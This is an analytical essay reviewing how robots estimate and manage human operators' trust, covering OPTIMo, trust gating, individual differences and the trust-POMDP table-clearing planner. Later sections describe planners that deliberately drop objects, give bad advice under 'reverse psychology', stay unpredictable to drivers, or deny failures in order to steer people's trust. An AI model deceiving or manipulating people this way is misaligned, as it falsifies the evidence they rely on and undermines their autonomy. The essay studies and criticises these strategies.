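*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) fully explains OPTIMo, the estimator that maintains a probability distribution over an operator's trust. In the underlying experiments, a person supervised a simulated drone as it followed a line on the ground, such as a coastline or a highway. The supervisor took over by pushing a stick and handed control back by releasing it.

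OPTIMo divides a session into short windows, three seconds long in the main example. For each window $k$, it records the robot's performance $p_k$, whether the supervisor intervened, and whether something else, such as a change of target, gave the supervisor a reason to intervene ($e_k$). Trust $t_k$ runs from 0 to 1.

The first step predicts how trust will move, given how well the robot is doing. The expected new value is

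$$\mu_k = t_{k-1} + a + b\,p_k + c\,(p_k - p_{k-1})$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights that OPTIMo fits to each person separately, because people differ so much. For one participant, three seconds of good performance raised expected trust by 0.0064. A first failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further window of failure by 0.0089. The prediction is a spread of possible values around $\mu_k$, so uncertainty grows at this step.

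The second step narrows the spread again by checking each possible level of trust against what the supervisor did. The probability of an intervention is

$$P(\text{intervene}) = S\big(w_0 + w_1 t_k + w_2 (t_k - t_{k-1}) + w_3 e_k\big)$$

where $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Low trust, falling trust and outside causes all make an intervention more likely. OPTIMo then uses Bayes' rule to update the predicted distribution of trust. If the supervisor has also reported a gain or loss of trust, or given a rating, that report enters the calculation in the same way.

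The fitted weights show how strongly inaction can count as evidence of trust in OPTIMo. For the same participant, with trust steady at 0.8 and no outside cause, the equation gives a 99.6% chance of an intervention within three seconds. With trust steady at 0.9 under the same conditions, the chance is close to zero. Three seconds without an intervention are therefore about 250 times as likely at 0.9 as at 0.8.

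Xu trained this participant's model on five sessions and tested it on five more. In 72% of windows, the model correctly predicted whether the participant would intervene. Its trust estimates correlated strongly with the participant's own ratings ($\rho = 0.91$), though there were only five ratings to compare.

The data came from 21 roboticists whose only task was to watch the drone. A score on the screen grew at a tenth of the normal rate whenever they intervened, and they lost points if they let the drone stray too far. These rules kept them attentive but also gave them a reason unrelated to trust to leave the drone alone.

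When participants repeated the same scenarios, their trust ratings changed significantly but their rate of intervention did not. Xu takes this as a reason to model trust over time. It also suggests that similar behaviour can accompany different levels of trust in the same person.

### An operator who is too busy to intervene

OPTIMo's equation accounts for outside reasons to intervene, but not for outside reasons not to intervene, such as a second robot that needs the operator's attention. A simplified estimator shows the effect this omission can have.

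Suppose an operator who trusts the robot leaves it alone in 90% of episodes. One who distrusts it leaves it alone in 40% of episodes if she is free to act, but in 90% if she is busy. The estimator ignores busyness and starts from even odds. After three hands-off episodes in a row, it calculates

$$P(\text{trust}) = \frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.4^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.793} \approx 92\%$$

For a busy operator the right calculation is

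$$P(\text{trust}) = \frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.9^3} = 50\%$$

Her behaviour is not evidence of her trust, because she would have done the same whether or not she trusted the machine. More observations make the error worse. After ten hands-off episodes the estimate is 99.97%, but the correct figure is still 50%.

Allowing for the possibility that she might be busy helps, even without knowing whether she is. If there is an even chance that she was busy throughout, the probability of trust after three hands-off episodes is 65%. More such episodes never raise it above about 67%, because she may have been busy during all of them.

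*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) makes a separate criticism of dynamic Bayesian networks, the family OPTIMo belongs to, which is that they have no mathematical account of how trust stabilises as someone works repeatedly with the same robot. The paper favours a beta distribution, which can narrow as evidence accumulates. But if the evidence is the inaction of a busy operator, the distribution will narrow around a wrong estimate.

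### When the estimate changes the evidence

Xu's use of OPTIMo was milder than trust gating. When estimated trust dropped, the robot behaved more conservatively, which Xu says was meant to regain trust. This use largely avoids a circularity that trust gating creates. Gating software treats reliance as trust and raises autonomy in response, which leaves the operator fewer chances to intervene. The software may then treat the lack of interventions as more trust, even if the operator's actual trust has not changed.

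When the same distrustful operator has time to act, she typically leaves the robot alone in four episodes out of ten and intervenes in six. Each hands-off episode multiplies the estimator's odds of trust by 2.25 (0.9 divided by 0.4), and each intervention divides them by six (0.6 divided by 0.1). Starting from even odds, the estimated probability that she trusts the robot falls below 0.1% after the ten episodes, which is correct because she distrusts it.

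Now suppose a busy spell has already pushed the estimate to 92%, and the gate has responded by removing most of the robot's stops for approval. The operator is free again and trusts the robot no more than before, but because she has fewer chances to intervene, she leaves it alone in eight episodes out of ten. Even if the estimator restarts at 50%, those ten episodes raise the estimate to 95%, so the robot keeps the autonomy it gained while she was distracted for a few minutes.

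The designer could correct the assumption by setting the distrustful operator's hands-off rate to 80% at this level of autonomy. The same ten episodes then give an estimate of 39%. This is no longer misleading, but the evidence is much weaker than when the robot stopped more often, because greater autonomy has reduced the information that could justify it.

Li and Zhang built a loop of this kind into their message-based system. If a robot overrides nine out of ten instructions, an operator might stop sending them, and her silence could look like acceptance. Their practice rounds included robots with high and low autonomy, which may help if the model separates the effect of autonomy on messages from the effect of trust.

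### Asking, probing and measuring workload

One remedy is to ask operators directly, as Xu did, but participants could not confidently rate a robot they had never used. During the task, the gamepad vibrated every five to ten seconds to prompt a report, and some people pressed "trust gained" or "trust lost" by accident or in haste. OPTIMo has an error term for these misclicks. Frequent questions also interrupt the work and add mental strain, which makes them least suitable for operators who are already overloaded.

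Having the robot stop for approval at random moments would address the circularity more directly. Because the timing wouldn't depend on the robot's current estimate of trust, it would keep gathering evidence even as its autonomy grew. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes a robot that uses a model of trust and behaviour to plan its requests for assistance. These requests also produce evidence, but they don't remove the circularity if estimated trust determines their timing.

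Probes are slow, however, since a robot that probes once in every twenty tasks needs sixty tasks to collect three answers. Designers also cannot use them where a pause is dangerous, as in a burning building. Probes do remove the circularity, but they can still confuse trust with busyness, because a busy operator may approve whatever the robot proposes without looking.

To do that, the software needs a measure of workload. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied supervisors who had to track a target while overseeing a mobile robot that collected objects. In a laboratory, performance on a second task like this can indicate how busy someone is. An ordinary control room has no such convenient measure, and the available measures can disagree, as they did in the experiment by Pan and colleagues.

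The expected-loss comparison can use a good workload measure directly, so using that measure only to correct an estimate of trust seems a roundabout way to decide who should have control.

### Overall trust and the decision to delegate

Even an accurate measure of trust may not predict what someone will do. In the 2019 study *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues asked 400 people online to decide whether to let a simulated drone choose its own destination. Participants lost points for taking over and earned points for a successful mission. They first sent the drone to search for targets in different weather and saw the results. They then made similar decisions about mapping and fire-fighting without seeing the results.

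The drones differed in whether they could work well in bad weather and whether they took risks for a larger reward. After each decision, participants rated the drone's capability, its tendency to take risks and their overall trust in it.

Among the 200 people who had been paired with a robot, those who rated its capability and intention higher also tended to report more overall trust. But trust alone predicted delegation poorly. Xie and colleagues compared statistical models using the AIC, which measures fit with a penalty for complexity (lower is better). The model with only overall trust scored 82 points worse than the one that also included capability, intention and the participant's own preference, and a gap of ten is usually enough to dismiss the weaker model.

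Much of the difference came from whether the drone's apparent preferences matched the participant's. People who preferred the riskier option were more willing to delegate to a drone they considered risk-seeking, while cautious people were less willing. Two operators could report equal trust in the same drone and make opposite decisions, each sensible given their own preferences.

The other 200 participants believed that another person was choosing the drone's destination, although the same software chose it. They reported significantly more trust than the robot group but did not delegate significantly more often. A trust gate would have given the supposed human more autonomy because of a difference in trust that had no clear effect on what people chose.

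Overall trust was also hard to interpret when the task changed. Participants' capability ratings shifted more between searching and fire-fighting than between searching and mapping, which makes sense because fire-fighting requires different skills. Their ratings of the drone's willingness to take risks shifted more between searching and mapping. Overall trust shifted by about the same amount in both cases, so a robot could not infer from it alone which of the operator's beliefs had carried over to the new task. Xie and colleagues conclude that a robot working across several kinds of task needs to track people's beliefs about its capability and intentions as well as their overall trust.

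## Why the same robot earns different trust from different operators

Two operators can watch the same robot do the same work and trust it to different degrees. Part of the difference may exist before the robot has moved, because people differ in trust propensity, their general tendency to trust machines. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a paper about power-grid operators, describes trust propensity as one of three layers of trust identified by the researchers Hoff and Bashir. The other two are situational trust, which depends on current circumstances, and learned trust, which comes from experience with a system over time. Software that estimates an operator's trust usually produces a single number that mixes all three, and a trust gate acts on that number as if it were about the robot.

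### Different beliefs about an identical machine

In most experiments, each person sees a slightly different performance from the machine, so it is hard to show that people respond differently to the same one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, avoided this problem by scripting the AI. All 240 participants worked with an assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct solution, and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

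People with a higher trust propensity started with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher also started the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict, since doing well at one task is some evidence of a good system. In this case, carrying over estimates misled people because the assistant that was excellent with pictures was poor at grammar. Feedback then moved estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

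People's propensity to trust seems to affect what they say about a machine more than how they use it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which propensity did not predict reliance on AI advice. In *Can I get a second opinion?*, a thesis about a medical screening task, users' characteristics predicted their trust in the automation but not their use of it. A system that set autonomy by operators' trust ratings would therefore give more autonomy to the robots of trusting people, even if those people would use the robots no more than anyone else.

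### Locus of control in a search robot

Another trait that may matter is locus of control, the degree to which people think events in their lives depend on their own actions (internal) or on luck, fate and powerful others (external). *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) measured it in 20 people at the University of Birmingham, who then guided a simulated robot through a disaster site to a victim and back five times.

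Operators could steer by hand or click on a destination and let the robot drive there. In each run, noise disrupted the robot's laser for 30 seconds, and at another point the operator spent 30 seconds comparing pairs of rotated shapes. Ten operators did all the switching between manual and autonomous driving themselves. For the other ten, the robot could also switch modes, based on how well it was moving towards its goal.

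Among operators who did all the switching, those with a more internal locus of control trusted the robot less ($\rho = -.67$). Chiou and colleagues suggest that these people feel solely responsible for the outcome and so hesitate to hand over control. The correlation was not significant in the other group.

This is weak evidence. With ten people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to about −0.9. The researchers also compared locus of control with six other measures in each group, which makes 14 tests. If the tests were independent and locus of control had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 51%. Nobody in the sample had an external locus of control, so the experiment covers only part of the range.

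Operators in both groups used the robot's autonomy around 80% of the time, and neither trust nor locus of control was significantly correlated with how much they used it. Trust was almost uniformly high, so a real link between trust and use would have been hard to detect.

Operators' trust in the robot also rose with practice when the robot could switch control, from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale between the first and last runs. But their trust in themselves rose more, from 3.75 to 4.5. Sharing control according to trust in the robot would have given it more autonomy over those runs, even though the operators' ratings suggested that its advantage over them was shrinking.

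### Sorting operators into groups

If people's trust responds to performance in a few typical ways, a robot could work out which type of operator it has. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tried this with 51 people who supervised a simulated swarm searching for 30 survivors. The supervisors set how widely the swarm spread out, which traded speed against reliable detection, and pressed a button to report each rise or fall in their trust.

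The researchers' basic model is

$$T_{k+1} = A\,T_k + B\,P_k + G$$

where $T_k$ is trust at step $k$ and $P_k$ is how well the swarm has been finding survivors recently, relative to its longer record. $A$ sets how much trust carries over, $B$ how strongly it responds to performance, and $G$ is a constant drift. Each takes one value when performance is above expectation and another when it is below, so trust can fall faster than it rises.

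Daniel Williams and colleagues sorted people by their values of $A$. They called 59.2% ambivalent, 32.6% pessimistic (trust was quick to lose and slow to gain) and 8.2% optimistic (the reverse). When the swarm was doing well, a given improvement raised predicted trust about 13 times as much in the optimistic group as in the ambivalent one. In the pessimistic group, $B$ was negative, so finding survivors faster slightly lowered predicted trust, which is difficult to read as a judgement of the swarm's quality.

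I would not rely much on the exact groups, because the optimistic one contained about four people. The researchers stopped at three groups because using more left some people in a group of their own. Supervisors also affected the swarm's performance by choosing the spread, although the model uses the performance each person saw.

The researchers fitted their models to one session and tested them on the next. The group models had smaller worst errors than a single model for everyone, and the pessimistic and optimistic ones even beat models fitted to individuals on this measure. Daniel Williams and colleagues attribute this to people responding differently in the two sessions, which were only 30 seconds apart. Part of the advantage could come from comparing different numbers of people, because the worst error among four people tends to be smaller than the worst among 51.

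### When self-confidence changes what trust means

In Lee's pasteurization experiments, operators' use of automation followed the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) tested whether that difference is enough to explain people's use of automation. It used data from 340 people who steered a penguin past six obstacles in an online game. Before each of ten rounds, participants could turn on an "assistant", which multiplied their mouse movements by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5. The researchers assigned the factor at random and changed it halfway through. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the assistant and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

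The model treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states, each either high or low, that change with the player's results and the assistant's setting. Fitted to everyone's data together, it gives these probabilities of turning the assistant on:

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | 50% | 89% |

A confident player is about 8.5 times as likely to turn the assistant on when trust is high as when it is low, so turning it on is good evidence of trust. For an unconfident player, the same choice is almost no evidence of trust. A robot that infers trust from reliance therefore needs an estimate of its operator's confidence, and OPTIMo, for example, has no term for that.

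Oddly, the model also predicts that if a player with low trust and low self-confidence does worse in the next round, with more collisions and a slower time, the probability of moving to high trust is at least 98%. Katherine Williams and colleagues think such players blame themselves instead of the assistant. That may be right, but the model's trust estimates are based on reliance, not on the trust ratings. When self-confidence is low, reliance barely differs between high and low trust, so the "high trust" and "low trust" labels are least certain for these players.

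The model scored 0.72 at predicting reliance, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the simple difference between trust and self-confidence scored 0.58. This comparison favors the model, which has 152 parameters and appears to have been scored on the same people it was fitted to. The role of self-confidence is also unclear. Biswas and colleagues report in their abstract that it reduced reliance even with beliefs about the AI held constant, but in their introduction that it did not predict reliance once they controlled for those beliefs.

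A trust rating can depend heavily on the person giving it. Players with a self-confidence of 100 rated their trust in the assistant about 34 points higher than players with a self-confidence of 0, after allowing for collisions, time, practice and whether the assistant was on. The number of collisions had no significant effect on trust. Some of the 34 points may come from people who choose high numbers on any scale, but a trust gate would still respond to those numbers.

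### Two operators and one threshold

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of such differences under a fixed threshold. Ana and Ben each supervise the tunnel robot. Both succeed on 70% of tasks by hand, and the robot succeeds on 80%. They watch the same 20 episodes, and the robot succeeds in 16 of them.

Ana is trusting by temperament and starts at 90%, as if she had already seen nine successes in ten. Ben starts at 50%, as if he had seen five. If $s$ is the number of these imagined successes and both update by Bayes' rule, their trust afterwards is

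$$T = \frac{s + 16}{10 + 20}$$

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trust at the start | 90% | 50% |
| Trust after 20 episodes | 83% | 70% |
| Decision with a threshold of 75% | Robot drives | Ben drives |
| Success rate | 80% | 70% |

Ben's success rate is ten percentage points lower than Ana's because he began with a different opinion. He would need to see 30 more episodes at the same rate to reach the threshold, but he may not see them because the gate has just given him the steering. If both operators revised their opinions only half as much as Bayes' rule requires, as people did on average in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, Ana would be at 87% and Ben at 60%, twice as far apart.

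If both succeeded on 90% of tasks by hand, Ben's allocation would be right and Ana's wrong. When two operators are equally skilled and their mistakes are equally harmful, comparing expected losses favors the same allocation for both, so a threshold between their levels of trust assigns control wrongly for one of them.

### When different treatment is justified

The operators' skills may differ. If Ben succeeded on 85% of tasks by hand, he should drive and Ana should not, and the gate does assign control that way. But it would have done the same if their skills were reversed. Trust could substitute for a measure of skill only if skilled operators trusted the robot less. In the penguin game, players with fewer collisions were more self-confident, and self-confident players gave higher trust ratings. A gate based on those ratings could easily have given the most help to the most skilled players.

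Ben's doubts may also come from experience, perhaps from watching the same type of robot get stuck on valves at another plant. His low starting trust would then contain information about the machine that the designer should want to use. The gate reads 70% either way, so its reading can't be used to distinguish a bad experience from a wary temperament. Asking Ben why he doubts the robot would be more useful than measuring his trust.

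Differences in attitude to risk are harder to dismiss as error. Suppose the robot is faster than either operator but scrapes the wall more often. If Ben owned the robot and cared more about the paint than the time, he would be entitled to drive it himself. In a chemical plant, a ruptured acid line could harm other people, so Ben's tolerance for risk shouldn't decide who drives. Where an operator's preference counts, the robot can ask for it and use it to weigh speed against damage in the comparison. Trust is a poor substitute for asking, as Xie and colleagues found when cautious and risk-seeking people made different decisions about the same drone.

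### Personal baselines

A common-sense fix is to compare each operator's trust with that person's usual level. A drop can then serve as a warning. If the robot fails three times in a row after the first 20 episodes, Ana's trust falls from 83% to 76% and Ben's from 70% to 64%. The drops are similar even though the levels differ, so both point to a change in the robot.

But the result depends on when the software records the baseline. Relative to a baseline recorded at the start, Ana's trust fell by 7 points over the first 20 episodes and Ben's rose by 20. A gate based on those changes would take autonomy away from Ana's robot and give more to Ben's, although both had watched the same 16 successes. If a robot has always been bad and its operator has always trusted it, there will be no change in trust to set off the alarm.

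People also differ in how much their trust changes. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), which tested 225 people on a baggage-screening task, notes that the same change in a machine's capabilities can shift trust substantially for some people and only slightly for others. The software would have to learn how readily each operator's trust changes as well as its usual level, but the individual models that Daniel Williams and colleagues fitted to one session did not carry over well to the next.

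To find out whether a starting level was warranted, a designer could have each operator rate a robot whose success rate is known. After the 20 episodes at 80% success, Ana's rating is 3 points too high and Ben's is 10 points too low, so the software could subtract 3 from her later ratings and add 10 to his. These corrections go out of date as the operators learn. After another 100 episodes at the same rate, Ben's trust would be 78%, and adding 10 points would raise it to 88%, well above the robot's actual 80%. Where the designer already knows the success rate, the gate could use it directly. Corrected ratings would be most useful in conditions where the robot has no record yet, provided the operator can see something its sensors miss.

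## A table-clearing robot that plans around human trust

A trust gate sets the robot's autonomy to match the operator's current trust. A robot can also choose its actions partly for their effect on trust, so that the operator makes better decisions later. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a planner that does this for a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help (*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2019).

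The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it carry on or steps in and moves the object herself. The robot chooses the order, but she decides who moves each object, so the robot can affect how control is shared only by influencing her choices.

### When the robot should take the glass

The team earns points for each object:

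| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is higher when the robot succeeds than when the person intervenes, because the robot's success saves the person effort. A dropped bottle does no harm, a dropped can spills its contents, and a dropped glass breaks.

If the robot succeeds with the glass with probability $p$, letting it try earns on average

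$$3p - 9(1-p) = 12p - 9$$

Stepping in earns 0, so the robot should take the glass only if $p$ is above 75%. For the can, the average score is $6p - 4$, so the threshold is two-thirds. The robot should always take the bottles, since it can't lose points on them.

None of these thresholds depends on the person's trust. They come from applying the expected-loss benchmark to table clearing, assuming for simplicity that the person never drops anything. If she broke the glass one time in ten, losing the same 9 points, stepping in would earn −0.9 points on average and the robot's threshold would fall to 67.5%.

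Trust affects who moves the glass, because the person acts on her own estimate of $p$. If she thinks the robot succeeds 60% of the time, she has good reason to step in, even if the robot never fails. The planner is designed to prevent such mistakes.

### Trust as a hidden state

A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, actions and rewards, where the next state depends only on the current state and the actions taken. Software can use this description to find the actions that earn the most reward over the whole task, including actions whose reward comes only later. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the software can't observe part of the state, so it plans using a probability distribution over the hidden part, which it updates after each observation.

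Chen and colleagues call their version the trust-POMDP. The visible part of the state is which objects are still on the table, and the hidden part is the person's trust $\theta$, on a scale from 1 to 7. After each object, the expected new level of trust is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \alpha_e\,\theta_t + \beta_e$$

with some random variation around it. The coefficients $\alpha_e$ and $\beta_e$ depend on what just happened, such as a success with a bottle or an intervention at the glass. To fit them, Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and answered four questions about their trust after every object. Successes raised trust. Failures lowered it, and lowered it more when it had been high. Interventions left it about the same or slightly lower.

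A second equation links trust to the person's choice. Her belief $b$ that the robot will succeed with an object depends on her trust, and the probability that she lets it carry on is

$$P = S\big(b\,r_S + (1-b)\,r_F\big)$$

where $r_S$ and $r_F$ are the points for success and failure, and $S$ is the function that OPTIMo also uses to turn any number into a probability. If she believes the robot will succeed with the glass 90% of the time, the sum in brackets is 1.8 and she lets it try with a probability of 86%. If she believes 60%, the sum is −1.8 and the probability is 14%. With a bottle she has nothing to lose, so the probability only varies between 50% and 73%, whatever she believes. In this model, trust matters most for the objects that are most costly to drop.

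The order in which the robot clears the objects therefore matters. Suppose she would let the robot take the glass 40% of the time at the start, and 80% of the time after watching it move everything else. A robot that never fails would earn an average of 1.2 points from the glass if it tries to take it first, and 2.4 if it tries to take it last. Her reactions to each move also help the planner estimate her trust.

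The evidence that trust improves predictions of people's choices is thin. Chen and colleagues compared this model with one in which a person's belief about each object never changes. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes the observed choices more probable, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. But by a simple count, the model with trust has seven parameters and the other has three. Xie and colleagues used the AIC to penalise complexity, and a lower AIC is better. The AIC is about 320.7 with trust and 318.8 without it, so the model without trust does slightly better. This comparison is rough because the AIC assumes the best-fitting parameter values, whereas Chen and colleagues fitted theirs by a Bayesian method. They attribute the low log-likelihoods of both models to large differences between people.

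### Tests with a robot that never failed

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a "myopic" planner that ignored trust. The myopic robot reached for the most valuable objects first: the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. It didn't receive people's answers to the trust questions, so it relied on its own estimate of their trust.

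| | Online, with videos | In person, with the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Difference in total reward | $F(1,199) = 7.81$, $p = .006$ | $F(1,18) = 11.22$, $p = .004$ |
| Effect size | 0.4 standard deviations | 1.5 standard deviations |
| Interventions on the can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |

The reductions are relative to the myopic group, so "100% lower" means nobody who worked with the trust-POMDP robot in person stopped it from taking the can. Chen and colleagues think the effect was weaker online partly because participants were watching a video and partly because some weren't paying full attention.

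The robot succeeded with every object in both studies, so its success rate was well above 75% and, by the scoring table, every intervention on the glass was a mistake. Anything that made people intervene less would have raised the score, whether or not it made their trust more accurate. The studies show that the planner can overcome unwarranted distrust of a robot that never failed, but not how it affects people when the robot sometimes fails.

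The myopic planner was also a weak baseline, because it reached for the most fragile object before people had seen the robot do anything. Neither study tested a fixed rule of moving the least risky objects first, which would have produced much the same order as the trust-POMDP without estimating anyone's trust. Trust rose similarly in both groups, which suggests that the trust-POMDP did better mainly because it left the glass until trust was already high.

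The in-person data also showed that a success in the first two steps raised trust more than the same success later. When Chen and colleagues added this effect to the model, the computed plan had the robot move the can second instead of fourth. They didn't test the new plan on people. But if the order of the same five successes affects trust, a planner can increase trust without making the robot any more reliable.

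### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then asked what the planner would do if the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time. They answered with computed policies and simulations, without human participants.

At a 10% success rate, letting the robot take the glass loses 7.8 points on average, so the person should always step in. The planner now reverses its earlier order and has the robot reach for the glass first, because people trust the robot least at the beginning and are most likely to stop it then.

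Chen and colleagues next gave the robot the option of failing deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The new policy starts with the can as a test. If the person lets the robot take it, the planner infers that she trusts the robot too much. The robot then drops bottles on purpose to lower her trust before it reaches for the glass. If she stops it at the can, her trust is already low, and the robot goes for the glass without staging any failures. (One passage in the paper describes these two branches the other way round, which looks like a slip, since somebody who has just stepped in needs no further warning.)

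Lowering the bottle reward gives the planner more reason to fail on purpose. If the person would otherwise have let the robot move all three bottles, dropping them loses 0.9 points in total. Each extra percentage point in the probability that she rescues the glass is worth 0.078 points, so the staged failures make up for that loss if they raise the probability by about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, they would have to raise it by 38 percentage points.

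For comparison, Chen and colleagues computed a policy that maximised the person's trust and ignored the points. Under this policy the robot also reaches for the glass first, but here the reason is that if the person stops the robot, she doesn't see it fail and keeps her trust in it. However, a person who already trusts the robot may not stop it, and the policy's objective doesn't reward making her more careful first.

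Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the trust-maximising policy averaged −1.67 points and the trust-POMDP averaged −1.33. The difference was statistically significant, as even tiny differences are with that many runs, but it was only a tenth of a standard deviation, equivalent to about one broken glass in every 26 runs. The result still shows that maximising trust and maximising performance are different goals, since the better policy sometimes made people trust the robot less.

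### Following trust and managing it

A trust gate and the trust-POMDP both estimate trust, but they can respond to the same estimate in opposite ways:

| Robot's success rate with the glass | Person's trust | Trust gate | Trust-POMDP | Who should take the glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Low | Leaves the glass to the person | Moves the bottles first to raise trust | Robot |
| 10% | High | Takes the glass | Drops bottles to lower trust | Person |

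The gate gets both cases wrong because it follows the person's trust, which is mistaken. The trust-POMDP pushes trust towards the level that leads the person to make the right choice, which it can do only because Chen and colleagues gave it the robot's success rates. Competence determines who ought to move the glass, and the trust estimate helps the planner predict whether the person will let that happen.

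This is a more defensible use of trust than gating, but it depends on the planner starting with an accurate success rate. Suppose the planner assumes that the robot never drops the glass, when it actually succeeds 60% of the time. Each attempt then loses 1.8 points on average. If the planner builds enough trust to raise the chance that the person permits an attempt from 40% to 80%, the expected loss doubles from 0.72 points to 1.44, because her distrust had been preventing some of the attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the robot's abilities don't change, although in practice they might.

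Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found the same dependence in simulation. Their robot scans buildings for threats and recommends whether a human teammate should put on heavy protective gear. High trust was valuable when the planner treated the robot's readings as the truth. When they made it treat the human's prior information as the better guide, low trust became more valuable, because the human would then ignore the robot.

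### The objection from deception

Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, and a staged failure takes advantage of this. Someone who sees three bottles fall concludes that the robot is clumsy, so she rightly guards the glass but now misjudges the robot's skill with bottles. The model doesn't penalize this new mistake because it represents trust as a single number for the whole robot, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. This simplification may also make staged failures look more effective than they are. If she judges each skill separately, seeing the robot drop a bottle may barely change how much she trusts it with the glass.

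In the robot's defence, it shares her goal, since she presumably wants the glass intact, and a few dropped bottles seem a minor loss. But the objection also concerns her autonomy, and a good outcome doesn't answer that part of it. The decision to step in is hers, and the robot has falsified the evidence she uses to make it. Anyone who later services the robot may also be misled, and spend an afternoon looking for a gripper fault that doesn't exist.

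Staged failures also make real ones less informative. Suppose a competent robot drops a bottle 2% of the time and a clumsy one 30%. A drop is 15 times as likely to come from the clumsy robot. If competent robots stage enough failures to raise their rate to 20%, a drop is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the clumsy one. People who know about the practice would learn little from a failure, even when they most needed the warning.

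Simulations by Guo and colleagues show how manipulation can arise from an ordinary goal. They compared two assumptions about people with low trust. Under "disuse", people ignore the robot and use their own judgement. Under "reverse psychology", they do the opposite of what it recommends. When the planner used the reverse psychology assumption and was optimised only for the mission, it had the robot give a distrustful teammate bad advice so that she would reject it and do the right thing. At middling levels of trust, it could favour lowering her trust, because failures in the model changed trust twice as much as successes did. Under the disuse assumption, the planner didn't manipulate her.

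To correct this, Guo and colleagues added a "trust-seeking" reward. Despite the name, the robot earns this bonus when its recommendation matches what is really in the building, not for being liked. The bonus shrinks from about 30 points at the first of 15 sites to almost nothing at the last. The change removed most of the manipulation, but its effect on the mission score depended on initial trust. With an accurate robot and a teammate who really did use reverse psychology, the average score barely changed when initial trust was high (from −798 to −801), but worsened from −768 to −833 when it was low, because honest advice lowers the score if the teammate does the opposite. Guo and colleagues cite evidence of such behaviour only between people, so it is unclear how often anyone treats a robot this way.

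The person and the robot may not share a goal either. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) observe that people assume a robot acts rationally and read its goals from its actions. A robot whose planner models this habit can use it to pursue its own objective more efficiently. The influence wasn't always harmful in their work, since it could lead to communicative behaviour that got people more involved. But the person doesn't choose the direction of that influence.

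The conflict is clearer in driving. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. If the car is predictable and polite, drivers learn to block it. The controller therefore has an influence mode, which keeps drivers unsure of what the car will do so that they give way, and a trust mode, which makes the car's behaviour easy to predict. An adaptive version switches to influence mode when too many recent merges have failed or when the driver seems to expect the car to yield.

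Thirty people drove against each version 20 times in a simulator. Their median rating of trust in the car's safety, out of 7, was 5 for the trust mode, 3 for the adaptive version and 2 for the influence mode. The adaptive version held drivers back about as well as the influence mode did, but people found it less comfortable and harder to predict than the trust mode. Here the planner gives up some of the driver's trust to get the car into her lane. Even if this benefits traffic, it does not correct her trust for her own good.

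A planner that aims to protect trust could also do so dishonestly. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports an experiment on what a delivery robot should say after a failure. A long explanation worked best for repairing low trust, but denial worked best for preventing a loss of trust. The stated next step is to use the paper's fitted model to compute an optimal policy for managing trust. If the only goal were to keep trust high, the optimal policy under that model would be to deny failures.

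Trust can also rise without better results. In a pilot study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people trusted a social robot more when it offered help and adapted its dialogue than when it only answered direct requests, as long as communication was working. Overall task accuracy did not reliably differ. Friendly behaviour may be worthwhile in itself, but it also lets a trust-managing planner raise trust without making the robot more competent.

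### Correcting trust honestly

But a robot can influence trust without deceiving people or dropping objects. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), the robot uses verbal, visual, audible or physical cues to lower excessive trust and repair insufficient trust. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025), Mazzola, Ali and colleagues also want trust to match a robot's skills, and they propose that robots communicate their intentions and goals clearly.

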